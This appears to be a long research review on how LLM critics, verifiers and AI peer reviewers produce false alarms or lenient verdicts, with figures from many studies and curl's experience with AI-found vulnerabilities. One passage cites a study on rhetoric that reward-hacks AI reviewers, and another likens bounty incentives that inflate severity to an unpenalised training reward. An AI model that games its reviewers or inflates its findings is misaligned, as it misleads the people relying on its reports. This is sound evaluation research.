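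Mahmud tested three models, separately varying when they gave their answer and whether they were told to trace the design's logic step by step. The table gives the average rates.

| Order | Told to trace the logic? | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then reason | No | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| Verdict, then reason | Yes | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Reason, then verdict | No | 28.1% | 8.8% |
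| Reason, then verdict | Yes | 17.8% | 8.8% |

The tracing instruction helped only when the reasoning came before the verdict. The two changes together cut false rejection by about two-thirds, and average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 86.7%.

For two of the three models, though, most of this change came from a shift in the criterion. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 61 to 21, but its missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. Their d′ rose by only 0.3 and 0.1, respectively, while c rose by 0.9 for both. Gemma 4 31B improved more clearly: its d′ rose by 0.7, and it missed no more bugs than before.

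The tradeoff could still be worthwhile. If a tenth of the modules were buggy, GPT-4.1's precision would rise from 16% to 34%. In 1,000 modules, the model would miss about seven more bugs but raise about 355 fewer false alarms.

Models that already reasoned at length changed little, and more reasoning can make a small model respond more strongly to an instruction to be strict. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models compare answers with a reference solution. Telling Phi-4-mini to be a strict judge lowered its accuracy from 88.2% to 86.9% when it gave a one-word verdict, but from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the model second-guessing correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, one of their best judges, changed by less than half a point either way.

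### Why repeated reviews make the same mistake

A majority vote removes errors only if they vary from one attempt to the next. Mahmud had three models review each module five times, with some randomness in their answers. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules. Voting lowered accuracy by up to 1.3 points and never raised it. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of the 228 modules.

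Suppose each of K votes is wrong with probability ε, and the errors of any two votes have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share of wrong votes is then

ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The average of five independent votes has a fifth of the variance of a single vote. If the correlation between votes is 0.95, the average has 96% of that variance, so the four extra votes barely reduce it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes by the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

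Voting sometimes helps, as it did for Bohnet and colleagues' critic of Blocksworld plans, perhaps because long checks can go wrong in different places. Combining models from different companies may also help, since their mistakes overlap less. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on only nine of Mahmud's modules, and were right on 217 of the 219 where they agreed. A team could run the modules they disagree on through a simulator. Both models were among the most accurate in the test, however, and a weaker pair would probably share more errors.

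### A lean inside the model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked for signs of a critic's bias in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Their critics write a paragraph checking each step of a mathematical solution, then name the first wrong step or report that there is none.

Some of Qwen3-8B's mistaken checks read like justifications for a verdict it had already reached. In one, it accepted a result as correct but objected to the use of an approximate decimal. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined the hidden state at the blank line before each paragraph, before the critic has written anything about the next step, and computed a "strict" direction.

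1. They had the critic check each of 500 faulty solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions whose error it found in some checks and missed in others.
2. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line before the paragraph on the faulty step.
3. They averaged these states separately for the checks that found the error and the checks that missed it, then subtracted the second average from the first.

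A "lenient" direction came from 500 correct solutions in the same way, as the average state before correct acceptances minus the average before false rejections. To steer the critic during a new check, they added a multiple α of a direction d to the hidden state h at every blank line, and rescaled the result to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖.

On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B passed up to 33.3% fewer faulty solutions with the strict direction and rejected up to 56.5% fewer correct ones with the lenient direction. Each direction made the other kind of error more common, as a change in the criterion would. The text of the critique changed along with the verdict. For example, the strict critic recalculated a sum it had previously just repeated, and found the mistake.

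This is good evidence that the critic is inclined to accept or reject a step before it writes its check. The strict direction could reflect recognition of real errors as well as bias, because by the blank line the critic has already read the whole solution and may have noticed the error in some runs.

Zhou and colleagues built a method on this finding, *VerifySteer*, in which a small neural network first estimates from the hidden states whether the solution is correct. The method then adds the strict direction if the solution is probably wrong, the lenient direction if it is probably right, and neither if the estimate is uncertain. It also skips any blank line where the hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction.

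The table gives averages across the four parts of ProcessBench. The "critical" prompt tells the model to be "as critical as possible", but also to recalculate and explain its analysis.

| Model and method | Errors correctly located | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, basic prompt | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critical prompt | 16.0% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critical prompt and selective steering | 19.1% | 31.2% |
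| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 55.2% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, critical prompt | 60.6% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, critical prompt and selective steering | 63.7% | 16.4% |

Selective steering improved both rates for both models, which a change in the criterion alone can't do. The extra discrimination comes from the small network, which extracts information about correctness that the critic has but doesn't fully use. The gain for Qwen3-8B is modest, and a majority vote over four checks did about as well with four times the computation. Zhou and colleagues tuned some steering settings on ProcessBench itself, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new problems.

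### When an account of careful checking raises suspicion

A critic's threshold also depends on what comes with the work. Chen and colleagues tested restaurant recommendations that came with no account of how the assistant had checked its work, a four-step summary of its checks, a walkthrough of every requirement, or the same walkthrough plus a claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement.

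When the customer reviews had no restaurant labels, Qwen3-next-80b rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account, 98% with the walkthrough and 96% with the longest account. The longest account also raised Gemma 3 27B's false rejection rate from 37% to 58%, and MiniMax-M2.5's from 53% to 75%. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, with no statistically clear trend.

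Length alone does not explain the increase, since Qwen did not reject the longest account most often. The prompt required the critics to verify claims against the evidence before deciding, so each extra claim may have given them one more they could fail to confirm.

Failure to confirm a claim was a common reason for false rejection, but usually not the main one. Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons for all 934 false rejections. Without labels, the critic most often complained that it couldn't match reviews to restaurants. Only about a tenth of the rejections without labels (roughly 60) treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. With labels, about half of the rejections (roughly 170) gave this reason.

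When the matching complaint disappeared, another objection partly replaced it. Both objections may have applied from the start, with one hidden because each rejection was counted in only one category. Or the critics may have been inclined to reject and given whatever reason was available, as some of Qwen3-8B's mathematical checks suggest. Either way, fixing the most common complaint removed fewer false alarms than a count of complaints would predict. Even with labels, Qwen3-next-80b's false rejections rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the longest account.

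### Critics that lean towards acceptance

Other critics accept too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. They correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because this task was to judge criticism, a model with the same bias would be a poor meta-verifier, approving most of the false criticisms it was supposed to catch.

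*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that most language models gave scientific papers higher ratings than human reviewers did, although GPT-5.4 sometimes gave lower ones.

The same model can be too strict on one task and too lenient on another. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 41% of Mahmud's correct hardware modules, but its ratings for papers at one conference averaged 2.43 points above the human ones. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition-level mathematical problems that Zhou and colleagues also used, it accepted 88% of correct solutions and located the error in only 4% of faulty ones. Both the prompts and the tasks differed, so these results can't show which caused the change. Still, one test isn't enough to call a model strict or lenient.

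### Does confidence fall on false alarms?

Users could filter out false alarms if critics were less confident in them. Chen and colleagues' critics gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each decision. The table shows average scores for three of the five critics.

| Model | Wrongly rejecting correct work | Correctly accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.6 | 91.3 |
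| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.1 | 79.8 |

The half-point difference for Qwen, which had the most false alarms, is too small to be useful. MiniMax-M2.5's confidence fell by 6.6 points. The larger drops for Gemma and Claude look more promising, but they don't establish that filtering flags by confidence would work. That depends on whether a model is less confident in its false rejections than in its correct ones. If it is less confident whenever it rejects something, a cut-off would remove real faults along with the false ones.

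Mahmud's results are less encouraging. Gemma 4 31B stated full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and wrongly rejected 44 correct ones, so it was fully confident in at least 40 of those rejections. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 25.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 32.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

Mahmud describes the models that reason at length as well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence, for instance, was only three points above its accuracy. But the model was right 97% of the time, so stating full confidence in every answer would have produced the same gap.

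The Brier score gives a better idea of whether confidence helps to identify errors. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model with accuracy a that always stated a confidence of a would score a(1 − a), even though its confidence would not help to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. Only three of Mahmud's 12 models beat that score, by about 0.005 at most. These scores give little reason to expect that confidence helps to identify errors, although a model that is consistently too cautious or too bold could score poorly and still tend to be more confident when it is correct.

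Other kinds of judges are also overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often.

Training may help. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an untrained Qwen3-8B gave most answers the maximum rating of 10, whether or not they were correct. After training, its ratings were more spread out and followed the actual chance of a correct answer much more closely.

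No published study seems to compare calibration under a one-sided and a balanced prompt on the same work. The closest evidence comes from *VERDI* (2026), a method that breaks a judgement into smaller checks and estimates confidence from them. On two of its grading criteria, the checks were stricter than the human labels, and accuracy against those labels fell from 95.6% to 82.1% on one and from 100% to 91.4% on the other. But the confidence estimates separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than before, because they were low where the checks and labels differed.

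That is weak evidence that strictness improves calibration. The method identified 67 cases where a later review found the human labels out of date. If the strict verdicts were right in those cases, low confidence in them was a mistake, and correcting the labels could shrink or eliminate the improvement.

### Inflated severity

Critics often rate both how serious a fault is and how sure they are of it. If they rate minor problems as serious, telling them to report only serious faults will not keep nitpicks out.

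*Narratives Mislead* (2026) had eight models rate the severity of security flaws described in bug-bounty reports, which outside researchers send to companies in the hope of a reward. No model correctly rated more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Seven of the eight rated too many flaws as high severity, up to 123 when the true count was 77. The models showed no consistent bias for the most severe class, "critical", to which each assigned between 2 and 46 reports, against a true count of 43.

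Part of this inflation comes from missing information. The severity of a flaw can depend on how a company uses the affected software, but reports rarely explain this. The models tended to give higher ratings when this information was missing. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies instead put most reports in the medium class, so missing information does not necessarily raise ratings.

Severity is also hard to compare between critics. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how harshly models marked essays compared with trained human raters. On one set of essays, the gap between models was a third of the marking scale. Rewording the marking instructions reduced the gap to about a quarter and reversed which model was harsher in roughly one pair in five. The study found no evidence that these differences affect which model agrees best with human raters, but they matter wherever a decision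 depends on the score. A team that blocks a code change whenever the critic rates a fault "high" severity would therefore need to check the critic's ratings against human ones first, and again whenever it changes the prompt.

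## How many false findings do critics produce in scientific and security review?

The share of false findings varies widely. In an audit of AI peer reviewers on real scientific papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' findings were false, but two-thirds of their mathematical objections to machine-learning papers were. For tools that search whole codebases for security flaws, the share ranged from 9% to 100%. These figures are less certain than those for short programs because no set of tests can show conclusively whether a long paper or a large codebase contains a particular fault, so somebody has to judge each finding.

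The share of false findings is 100% minus precision and differs from the false-rejection rate. If a reviewer makes 19 sound comments and one false one on every paper, only 5% of its comments are false, but every author receives a false finding.

### An audit of AI peer reviewers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested twelve AI reviewers on 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted errors in three copies of each paper, 357 errors in all, to measure how many each reviewer detected. They left a fourth copy unaltered to measure how many false findings each reviewer produced.

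A published preprint can contain real mistakes, so the researchers did not assume that every finding on an unaltered copy was false. GPT-4.1 first picked out only the definite claims of error in each review and sorted them into four types, each with its own check.

| Type of finding | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|
| Citations | Two models read the cited papers, and a third broke ties |
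| Numbers | A model turned the claim into a calculation, which a program then ran |
| Mathematics | A module of the researchers' own reviewer, Skepthical, used computer algebra and a unit checker |
| General issues | Three models from different companies read the paper and voted |

Each finding was then classified as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The false share is the number of clear false positives divided by the number of all findings, so it may somewhat understate how often a reviewer with many ambiguous findings is wrong.

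On astrophysics papers, under 9% of each system's findings were false, except for two small open models trained on reviews or error detection. Those two had the highest shares of false findings in both fields and detected under 3% of the planted errors. On machine-learning papers, six of the other nine systems stayed below 10%. Skepthical, which combines several models with computer algebra, code execution and retrieval of cited papers, had 3 false findings out of 106 in astrophysics and 4 out of 99 in machine learning.

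Mathematical objections were much less reliable than other findings. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general comments. Mathematical objections made up half of all false findings in both fields.

These shares depend on automated judges that nobody checked against a person. The three models that judged general issues agreed only weakly, with pairwise correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.90 or higher for judging whether a review had caught a planted error. The panel may also have been too lenient, which would make the 3% figure for general comments too low. The models in *Beyond Consensus* approved most of the invalid feedback they saw. For mathematics, the checker came from Skepthical, one of the reviewers under test, so a weakness in that module could affect both Skepthical's findings and the grading of the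 other reviewers' findings.

### How a better prompt can raise the false share

Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models three prompts. The first was a single sentence asking for a referee report. The second was a 471-word checklist that named four kinds of error to look for, with brief examples. The third was the full 5,946-word prompt, which also explained in detail how to look for them. Each cell of the table gives the share of planted errors detected, followed by the share of findings on unaltered papers that were false.

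| Reviewer and field | One sentence | Checklist | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% / 8.7% | 68.9% / 17.1% | 61.3% / 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% / 1.0% | 52.5% / 19.3% | 53.3% / 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% / 7.0% | 20.9% / 27.3% | 37.3% / 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% / 9.2% | 76.1% / 21.4% | 81.1% / 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% / 5.9% | 65.9% / 10.9% | 72.2% / 11.5% |
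| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% / 3.5% | 48.9% / 21.4% | 51.1% / 22.7% |

With the full prompt, GPT-5.5 produced fewer false findings on machine-learning papers, 9 instead of 12. But its total findings fell much faster, from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9.2% to 13.0%. The full prompt roughly halved the number of general comments, which were rarely false, so mathematical objections, which were more often false, made up more of the remaining findings.

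An author would therefore see slightly fewer false findings per paper (0.6 instead of 0.8), from a reviewer that also detected more of the planted errors. The author would lose about half of the other comments. Some of those may have been useful and others nitpicks, but the audit did not measure how many mattered.

On astrophysics papers, the checklist raised the share of false findings to between 17% and 27%, mostly through mathematical objections. Telling a model to check the mathematics apparently made it report more mathematical errors, whether or not they existed. The detailed instructions lowered the share again in astrophysics but made little consistent difference in machine learning. With only 15 papers in each field, it is hard to say why the results differed.

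### Vulnerability detectors on whole projects

Security review produces far more false findings. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tools on 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of Linux. Five were specialised detectors built around language models, two were general coding agents, and four were traditional analysers that use no language model. OpenAI's Codex agent then inspected the code behind 6,442 warnings and labelled each warning real or false. People checked 621 of those labels and found 94% correct.

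Between 81% and 100% of the specialised detectors' warnings were false when the detectors used their original models. IRIS, a detector for Java, raised an average of 232 warnings per project, and 98% of those sampled were false. Even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, about 95% of the warnings from two of the C and C++ detectors were false.

The traditional analysers did little better, with false-alarm rates of 77% to 100%, so rates this high are not unique to language models. One of them, CodeQL, raised 6,345 warnings about a single project. Of these, 4,827 were about code that did not check for an empty result, although the project's conventions guaranteed that the result would never be empty.

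The two general agents raised far fewer warnings. Li and colleagues also tested them on 265 known vulnerabilities, which gives some idea of what each agent gained by raising more or fewer warnings. The counts in the table are calculated from the published results.

| Agent | Known vulnerabilities found | False warnings, C and C++ projects | False warnings, Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 165 of 265 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
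| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 192 of 265 | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

Claude Code found 27 more of the known vulnerabilities than Codex, but it raised 626 warnings in that test, while Codex raised 355. On the current projects, it raised three times as many warnings as Codex, but only 28 were real, compared with 35 of Codex's. Li and colleagues explain that Claude Code often reported suspicious code before checking whether dangerous data could reach it.

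Codex graded its own warnings, which could have biased the results in its favor. However, people checked up to five warnings labeled real and up to five labeled false for each tool on each project. Codex raised so few warnings that people probably checked nearly all of them, and self-preference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of 5,896 false warnings, again relying mostly on Codex to do so. In 3,734 of them (63%), the tool had misidentified the role of a piece of code, for example by treating a harmless operation as a dangerous one. In 861, it had not followed the relevant code through other functions, and in 543 it had missed an important line in complicated code. These totals mostly reflect the tools that produced the most warnings, so they are weak evidence of why Codex or Claude Code went wrong.

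### What curl's maintainers received

Among maintainers who handle security reports, Daniel Stenberg has given the most detailed accounts of how useful the findings are. He is the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. During 2025 and early 2026, curl received so many worthless machine-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities. LWN, a news site about free software, quotes Stenberg as saying that the dream of a payout is why "every report is labeled critical". A bounty pays for a real vulnerability and deducts nothing for a false one, so it creates the same incentive as a training reward with no penalty for invented flaws.

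The reports then improved quickly. By April 2026, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all involved AI, but it confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate was at least as high as in 2024, before machine-written reports arrived in large numbers. People chose which reports to submit, so the rate does not measure the precision of any particular model.

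False-positive rates are easier to measure in scans of a whole codebase. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that curl received in May 2026, produced with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The model had rechecked every finding against the source code, but that may not have helped when the answer was in the documentation. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were false positives.

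Soon afterwards, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The curl project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The largest set came in November 2026 from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the outcome for all 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

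| Curl's decision | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

The findings had a precision of 11% as vulnerability reports and 91% as reports of things to fix, since 41 of the 45 identified real problems. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Stenberg adds that the problems were more theoretical than those users report, since AI tends to find bugs that nobody has run into. But OSS Scanner found what he calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a memory error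 that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code.

### What developers count as a confirmed finding

Anthropic's own figures look much better than 11%. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects as high or critical severity. Anthropic reports that security firms, or in a few cases its own staff, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. So the model had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the valid ones.

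The definition of "valid" explains much of the contrast with curl. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if it falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project tries to defend against) or affects code that is not normally reachable. It relies on security firms to judge findings because maintainers may take much longer. Many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs would probably count as valid under this definition, and 91% of OSS Scanner's findings identified real problems, almost the same as Anthropic's 90.6%.

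Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the 23,019 candidates, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The precision of the other 21,119 is unknown. The published assessments concentrate on findings that the model rated most serious, so the rest may not hold up as well. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes by then, but fixes take time, so their number will lag behind the number of real faults.

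### When an apparent false finding is real

Benchmarks with planted errors can count a real finding as false. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied this in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, using questions that a model must answer from source passages. They changed one fact in the passages, such as turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into a 35% rise, and had three models answer from the altered version. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

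The judges had to flag any factual error, but the automatic label recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted one. If a judge flagged an answer that avoided the planted error, the flag counted as a false positive, even if the answer contained a different error.

One question was about how recent changes by the SEC, the US financial regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer did not contain the planted error, but it credited the SEC with a rule that the source attributed to FASB, a separate body that sets accounting standards. The judge correctly flagged this mistake, but the benchmark counted its verdict as incorrect.

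Selvam and Ghosh had a person review 25 of these apparent false positives. In 22, the judge had found a different real error. Another two had the wrong label and one was unclear, so none was a definite false alarm. The reviewer also examined 31 answers that the judges had passed, where any missed errors would have lowered the judges' scores, and found none.

The effect on a published false-alarm rate can be large. Suppose the judges raise A apparent false alarms and leave T sound answers unflagged, and a share v of the apparent false alarms turn out to be correct. Those answers no longer belong among the sound ones, so the corrected false-rejection rate is

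(1 − v)A / (T + (1 − v)A).

In this experiment, A was 209 and T was 878. The judges also correctly flagged the planted error 1,139 times. The table shows how the results would change for three values of v.

| Apparent false alarms that are correct | False-rejection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 84% |
| Half | 11% | 92% |
| 88% | 3% | 98% |

The last row uses Selvam and Ghosh's statistical bound. They found no false alarms among 25 cases, which is compatible with a true share of false alarms of up to about 12%. This bound may not hold for all 209 cases, because they chose the 25 to cover different kinds of answer instead of sampling at random, and only one person judged them.

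The experiment's design may also have caused many of the extra errors. In 176 of the 209 apparent false alarms, the answering model had refused to respond or had reported that the passages contradicted each other. Such an answer could fairly describe the altered passages and still be wrong about the originals, which the model never saw. Fourteen answers gave the original fact despite the altered passages, so they provide a stricter test of false alarms. The judges reviewed them 42 times in total and flagged none, though the sample is small.

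Rechecking removed much of the apparent false rejection in Farrag's code benchmark, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri's hand audit confirmed most of the false rejections it examined. A published false-alarm rate could therefore be several times too high or nearly right, and only checking a random sample of the disputed findings can show which.

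## When does a balanced reviewer do better than a one-sided one?

A balanced reviewer usually does better when people act directly on its verdict, unless a missed fault is far more harmful than a false alarm. A one-sided critic can do better when something reliable checks its findings before anyone acts on them. Prompts that let a model report that work is sound seem to reduce false alarms, but few experiments have also measured whether the model then misses more faults.

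### Asking what the work should do

Jin and Chen (2025) tried two alternatives to the explain-and-fix prompt. In the first, the model lists what the code must do to meet the requirement, marks each item "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied", and then decides whether the code meets all the essential ones. In the second, it summarises what the program should do, describes what the code does, and compares the two point by point.

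A function that averages a non-empty list of numbers has only one obligation, which is to return the sum divided by the length. Crashing on an empty list doesn't violate that obligation, so the model would have to misread the requirement to count the crash as a flaw. Both prompts also give the model something to write when the code is correct.

The table shows the average share of correct programs that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected, calculated from the published results.

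| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and fix | 56% | 51% | 41% |
| Verdict only | 37% | 38% | 28% |
| List obligations, then audit | 26% | 39% | 23% |
| Compare required and actual behaviour | 21% | 35% | 14% |

The largest change was GPT-4o's on HumanEval, where the false rejection rate fell from 89% with explain-and-fix to 28% with the first alternative and 15% with the second. The first alternative was 61 percentage points better than explain-and-fix and 20 points better than the verdict-only prompt, though the paper presents the 61 points as the gain over the verdict-only prompt. On MBPP, the alternatives hardly improved on the verdict-only prompt, and GPT-4o did worse when it listed obligations first, with a false rejection rate of 52% against 36% for the verdict-only prompt.

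Every program in the test was supposed to be correct, so a prompt that made the models accept everything would have scored best. Both alternative prompts also put the analysis before the verdict, a change that mostly made two of Mahmud's three models more lenient. A team should therefore test these prompts on code with known bugs before adopting them.

### Telling a reviewer what to do when unsure

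Reviewers of scientific papers often have to decide on weak evidence, so instructions for doubtful cases could matter a great deal. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a Sakana AI system that writes and reviews research papers. Its review form covers strengths as well as weaknesses, but the prompt instructs the model to be "critical and cautious" and to reject a paper if it is bad or the model is unsure. *TinyScientist* (2025), a framework for building research agents, includes the same rule and a positive version, which instructs the model to accept a paper if it is good or the model is unsure.

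Sakana's prompt comparisons test self-reflection, an example review and pooled reviews, so they don't isolate the effect of the negative rule. But Sakana's results show that the rule does not determine which way a reviewer leans. The first four rows of the table compare the reviewer's decisions on 500 papers with those of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy |
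|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, own decision | 76% | 4% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, accepting scores of 6 or more | 39% | 31% | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own decision | 0% | 95% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accepting scores of 8 or more | 61% | 20% | 0.59 |
| o4-mini, without the negative rule (2026) | 17% | 45% | 0.69 |

With the negative rule, GPT-4o rejected three-quarters of the papers the conference had accepted, while Claude accepted nearly everything. Replacing GPT-4o's own decision with a cut-off on its score moved c from −1.23 to −0.11, but d′ fell from 1.04 to 0.78. If a reviewer gives scores, a developer can therefore correct its bias toward accepting or rejecting without rewriting the prompt.

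The last row comes from a newer version of the system, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the reviewer a neutral role and pooled five reviews. The reviewer now leaned towards acceptance, but its d′ of about 1.1 was close to GPT-4o's. The model and the papers had also changed, so the new wording may not have caused the shift. Conference decisions are a noisy standard too. In an experiment at another conference, human reviewers had a false-rejection rate of 52% by the same measure.

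Strict instructions can correct a reviewer that is too generous, but they don't seem to make it better at ranking papers. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, tried ten prompts on 7,083 ICLR submissions. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated papers 1.46 points above human reviewers on average. Guidance that included choosing the lower rating when undecided cut the gap to 0.20 points, but only raised the correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking from 0.377 to 0.387. Another prompt, which told the model to settle on a rating and then usually lower it by about a point, brought the average within 0.05 points of the human average but lowered the correlation to 0.321. Subtracting a constant from every score would have corrected the average just as well without changing the ranking.

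*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A strict prompt lowered the average score from 6.30 to 4.93, but the rankings stayed similar to those from the standard prompt, with a correlation of 0.86.

Some prompts explicitly allow the reviewer to find nothing. One such prompt, in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), asks for at most five significant criticisms and puts factual correctness first. Scientists rated the criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three combined, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed, because a strong model might have done as well without permission to find nothing.

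A prompt that leans to one side can also contain a balanced rule. The prompt in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) tells an unsure reviewer to reject a bad paper and accept a good one, but also to ensure that "only the best papers are accepted".

### A finder and a checker

Another remedy keeps the critic one-sided but adds a second stage. A finder reports every possible flaw, and a checker discards the reports it cannot confirm. Meta-verification does something similar during training, whereas this check runs every time somebody uses the critic.

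In the earlier example, the critic reviews 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them faulty, and raises 98 true flags and 135 false ones. If a checker keeps 95% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, about 93 true flags and 27 false ones remain. Precision rises from 42% to 78%, but the team misses about five real faults that the critic had flagged.

A stricter threshold for the finder would achieve part of that gain without a checker. If the finder's d′ stayed at 3.09 and its threshold were raised until it caught only 93 faults, it would raise about 49 false flags. The checker accounts for the further drop from 49 to 27, which gives the two stages together a d′ of about 3.36.

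This assumes that the checker is equally likely to see through any false flag. Suppose instead that a share s of the false flags comes from a mistake that both models make, such as the same misunderstanding of a programming language, and that the checker always keeps those. The number of false flags that remain is then

135 × [s + 0.2(1 − s)].

| False flags due to shared mistakes | False flags left | Precision |
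|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 78% |
| 20% | 49 | 66% |
| 50% | 81 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 41% |

If a fifth of the false flags come from mistakes that the finder and checker share, the checker is no better than a stricter finder. If all of them do, its only effect is to discard real faults.

A finder and checker are likely to share mistakes when they are the same model, since repeated reviews by one model tend to agree even when they are wrong. In Song and colleagues' test on pull requests, a second model checked the findings and left about nine-tenths of the false ones in place. At that rate, about 121 of the 135 false flags above would remain. The checker should therefore be tested on the finder's own false flags, since a test with flags from elsewhere would miss the mistakes they share.

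A checker can also use evidence that the finder did not. It can run the program, as Jin and Chen's fix-guided filter does, or open a cited page. The Mythos report on curl shows why this matters, since the evidence against its false findings was in the documentation, not the source code.

### Testing each criticism statistically

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical test as the checker. Its four-step system criticises statistical models, which are mathematical descriptions of how data came about.

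1. GPT-4 Turbo reads descriptions of the data and the statistical model, and writes short programs. Each computes a number that might reveal a mismatch, such as the variance divided by the mean.
2. The system generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes the number for each.
3. It computes the same number for the real data. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the number is at least as large.
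4. It keeps the criticism only if the p-value is below a chosen limit, after correcting for the number of criticisms tested.

A critic that runs enough tests will find an apparent flaw by chance. With 20 independent tests and a 5% limit on false positives for each, a perfect statistical model would receive at least one false criticism 64% of the time. CriticAL uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. The limit for each of the 20 tests is then 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false criticism to at most about 5%.

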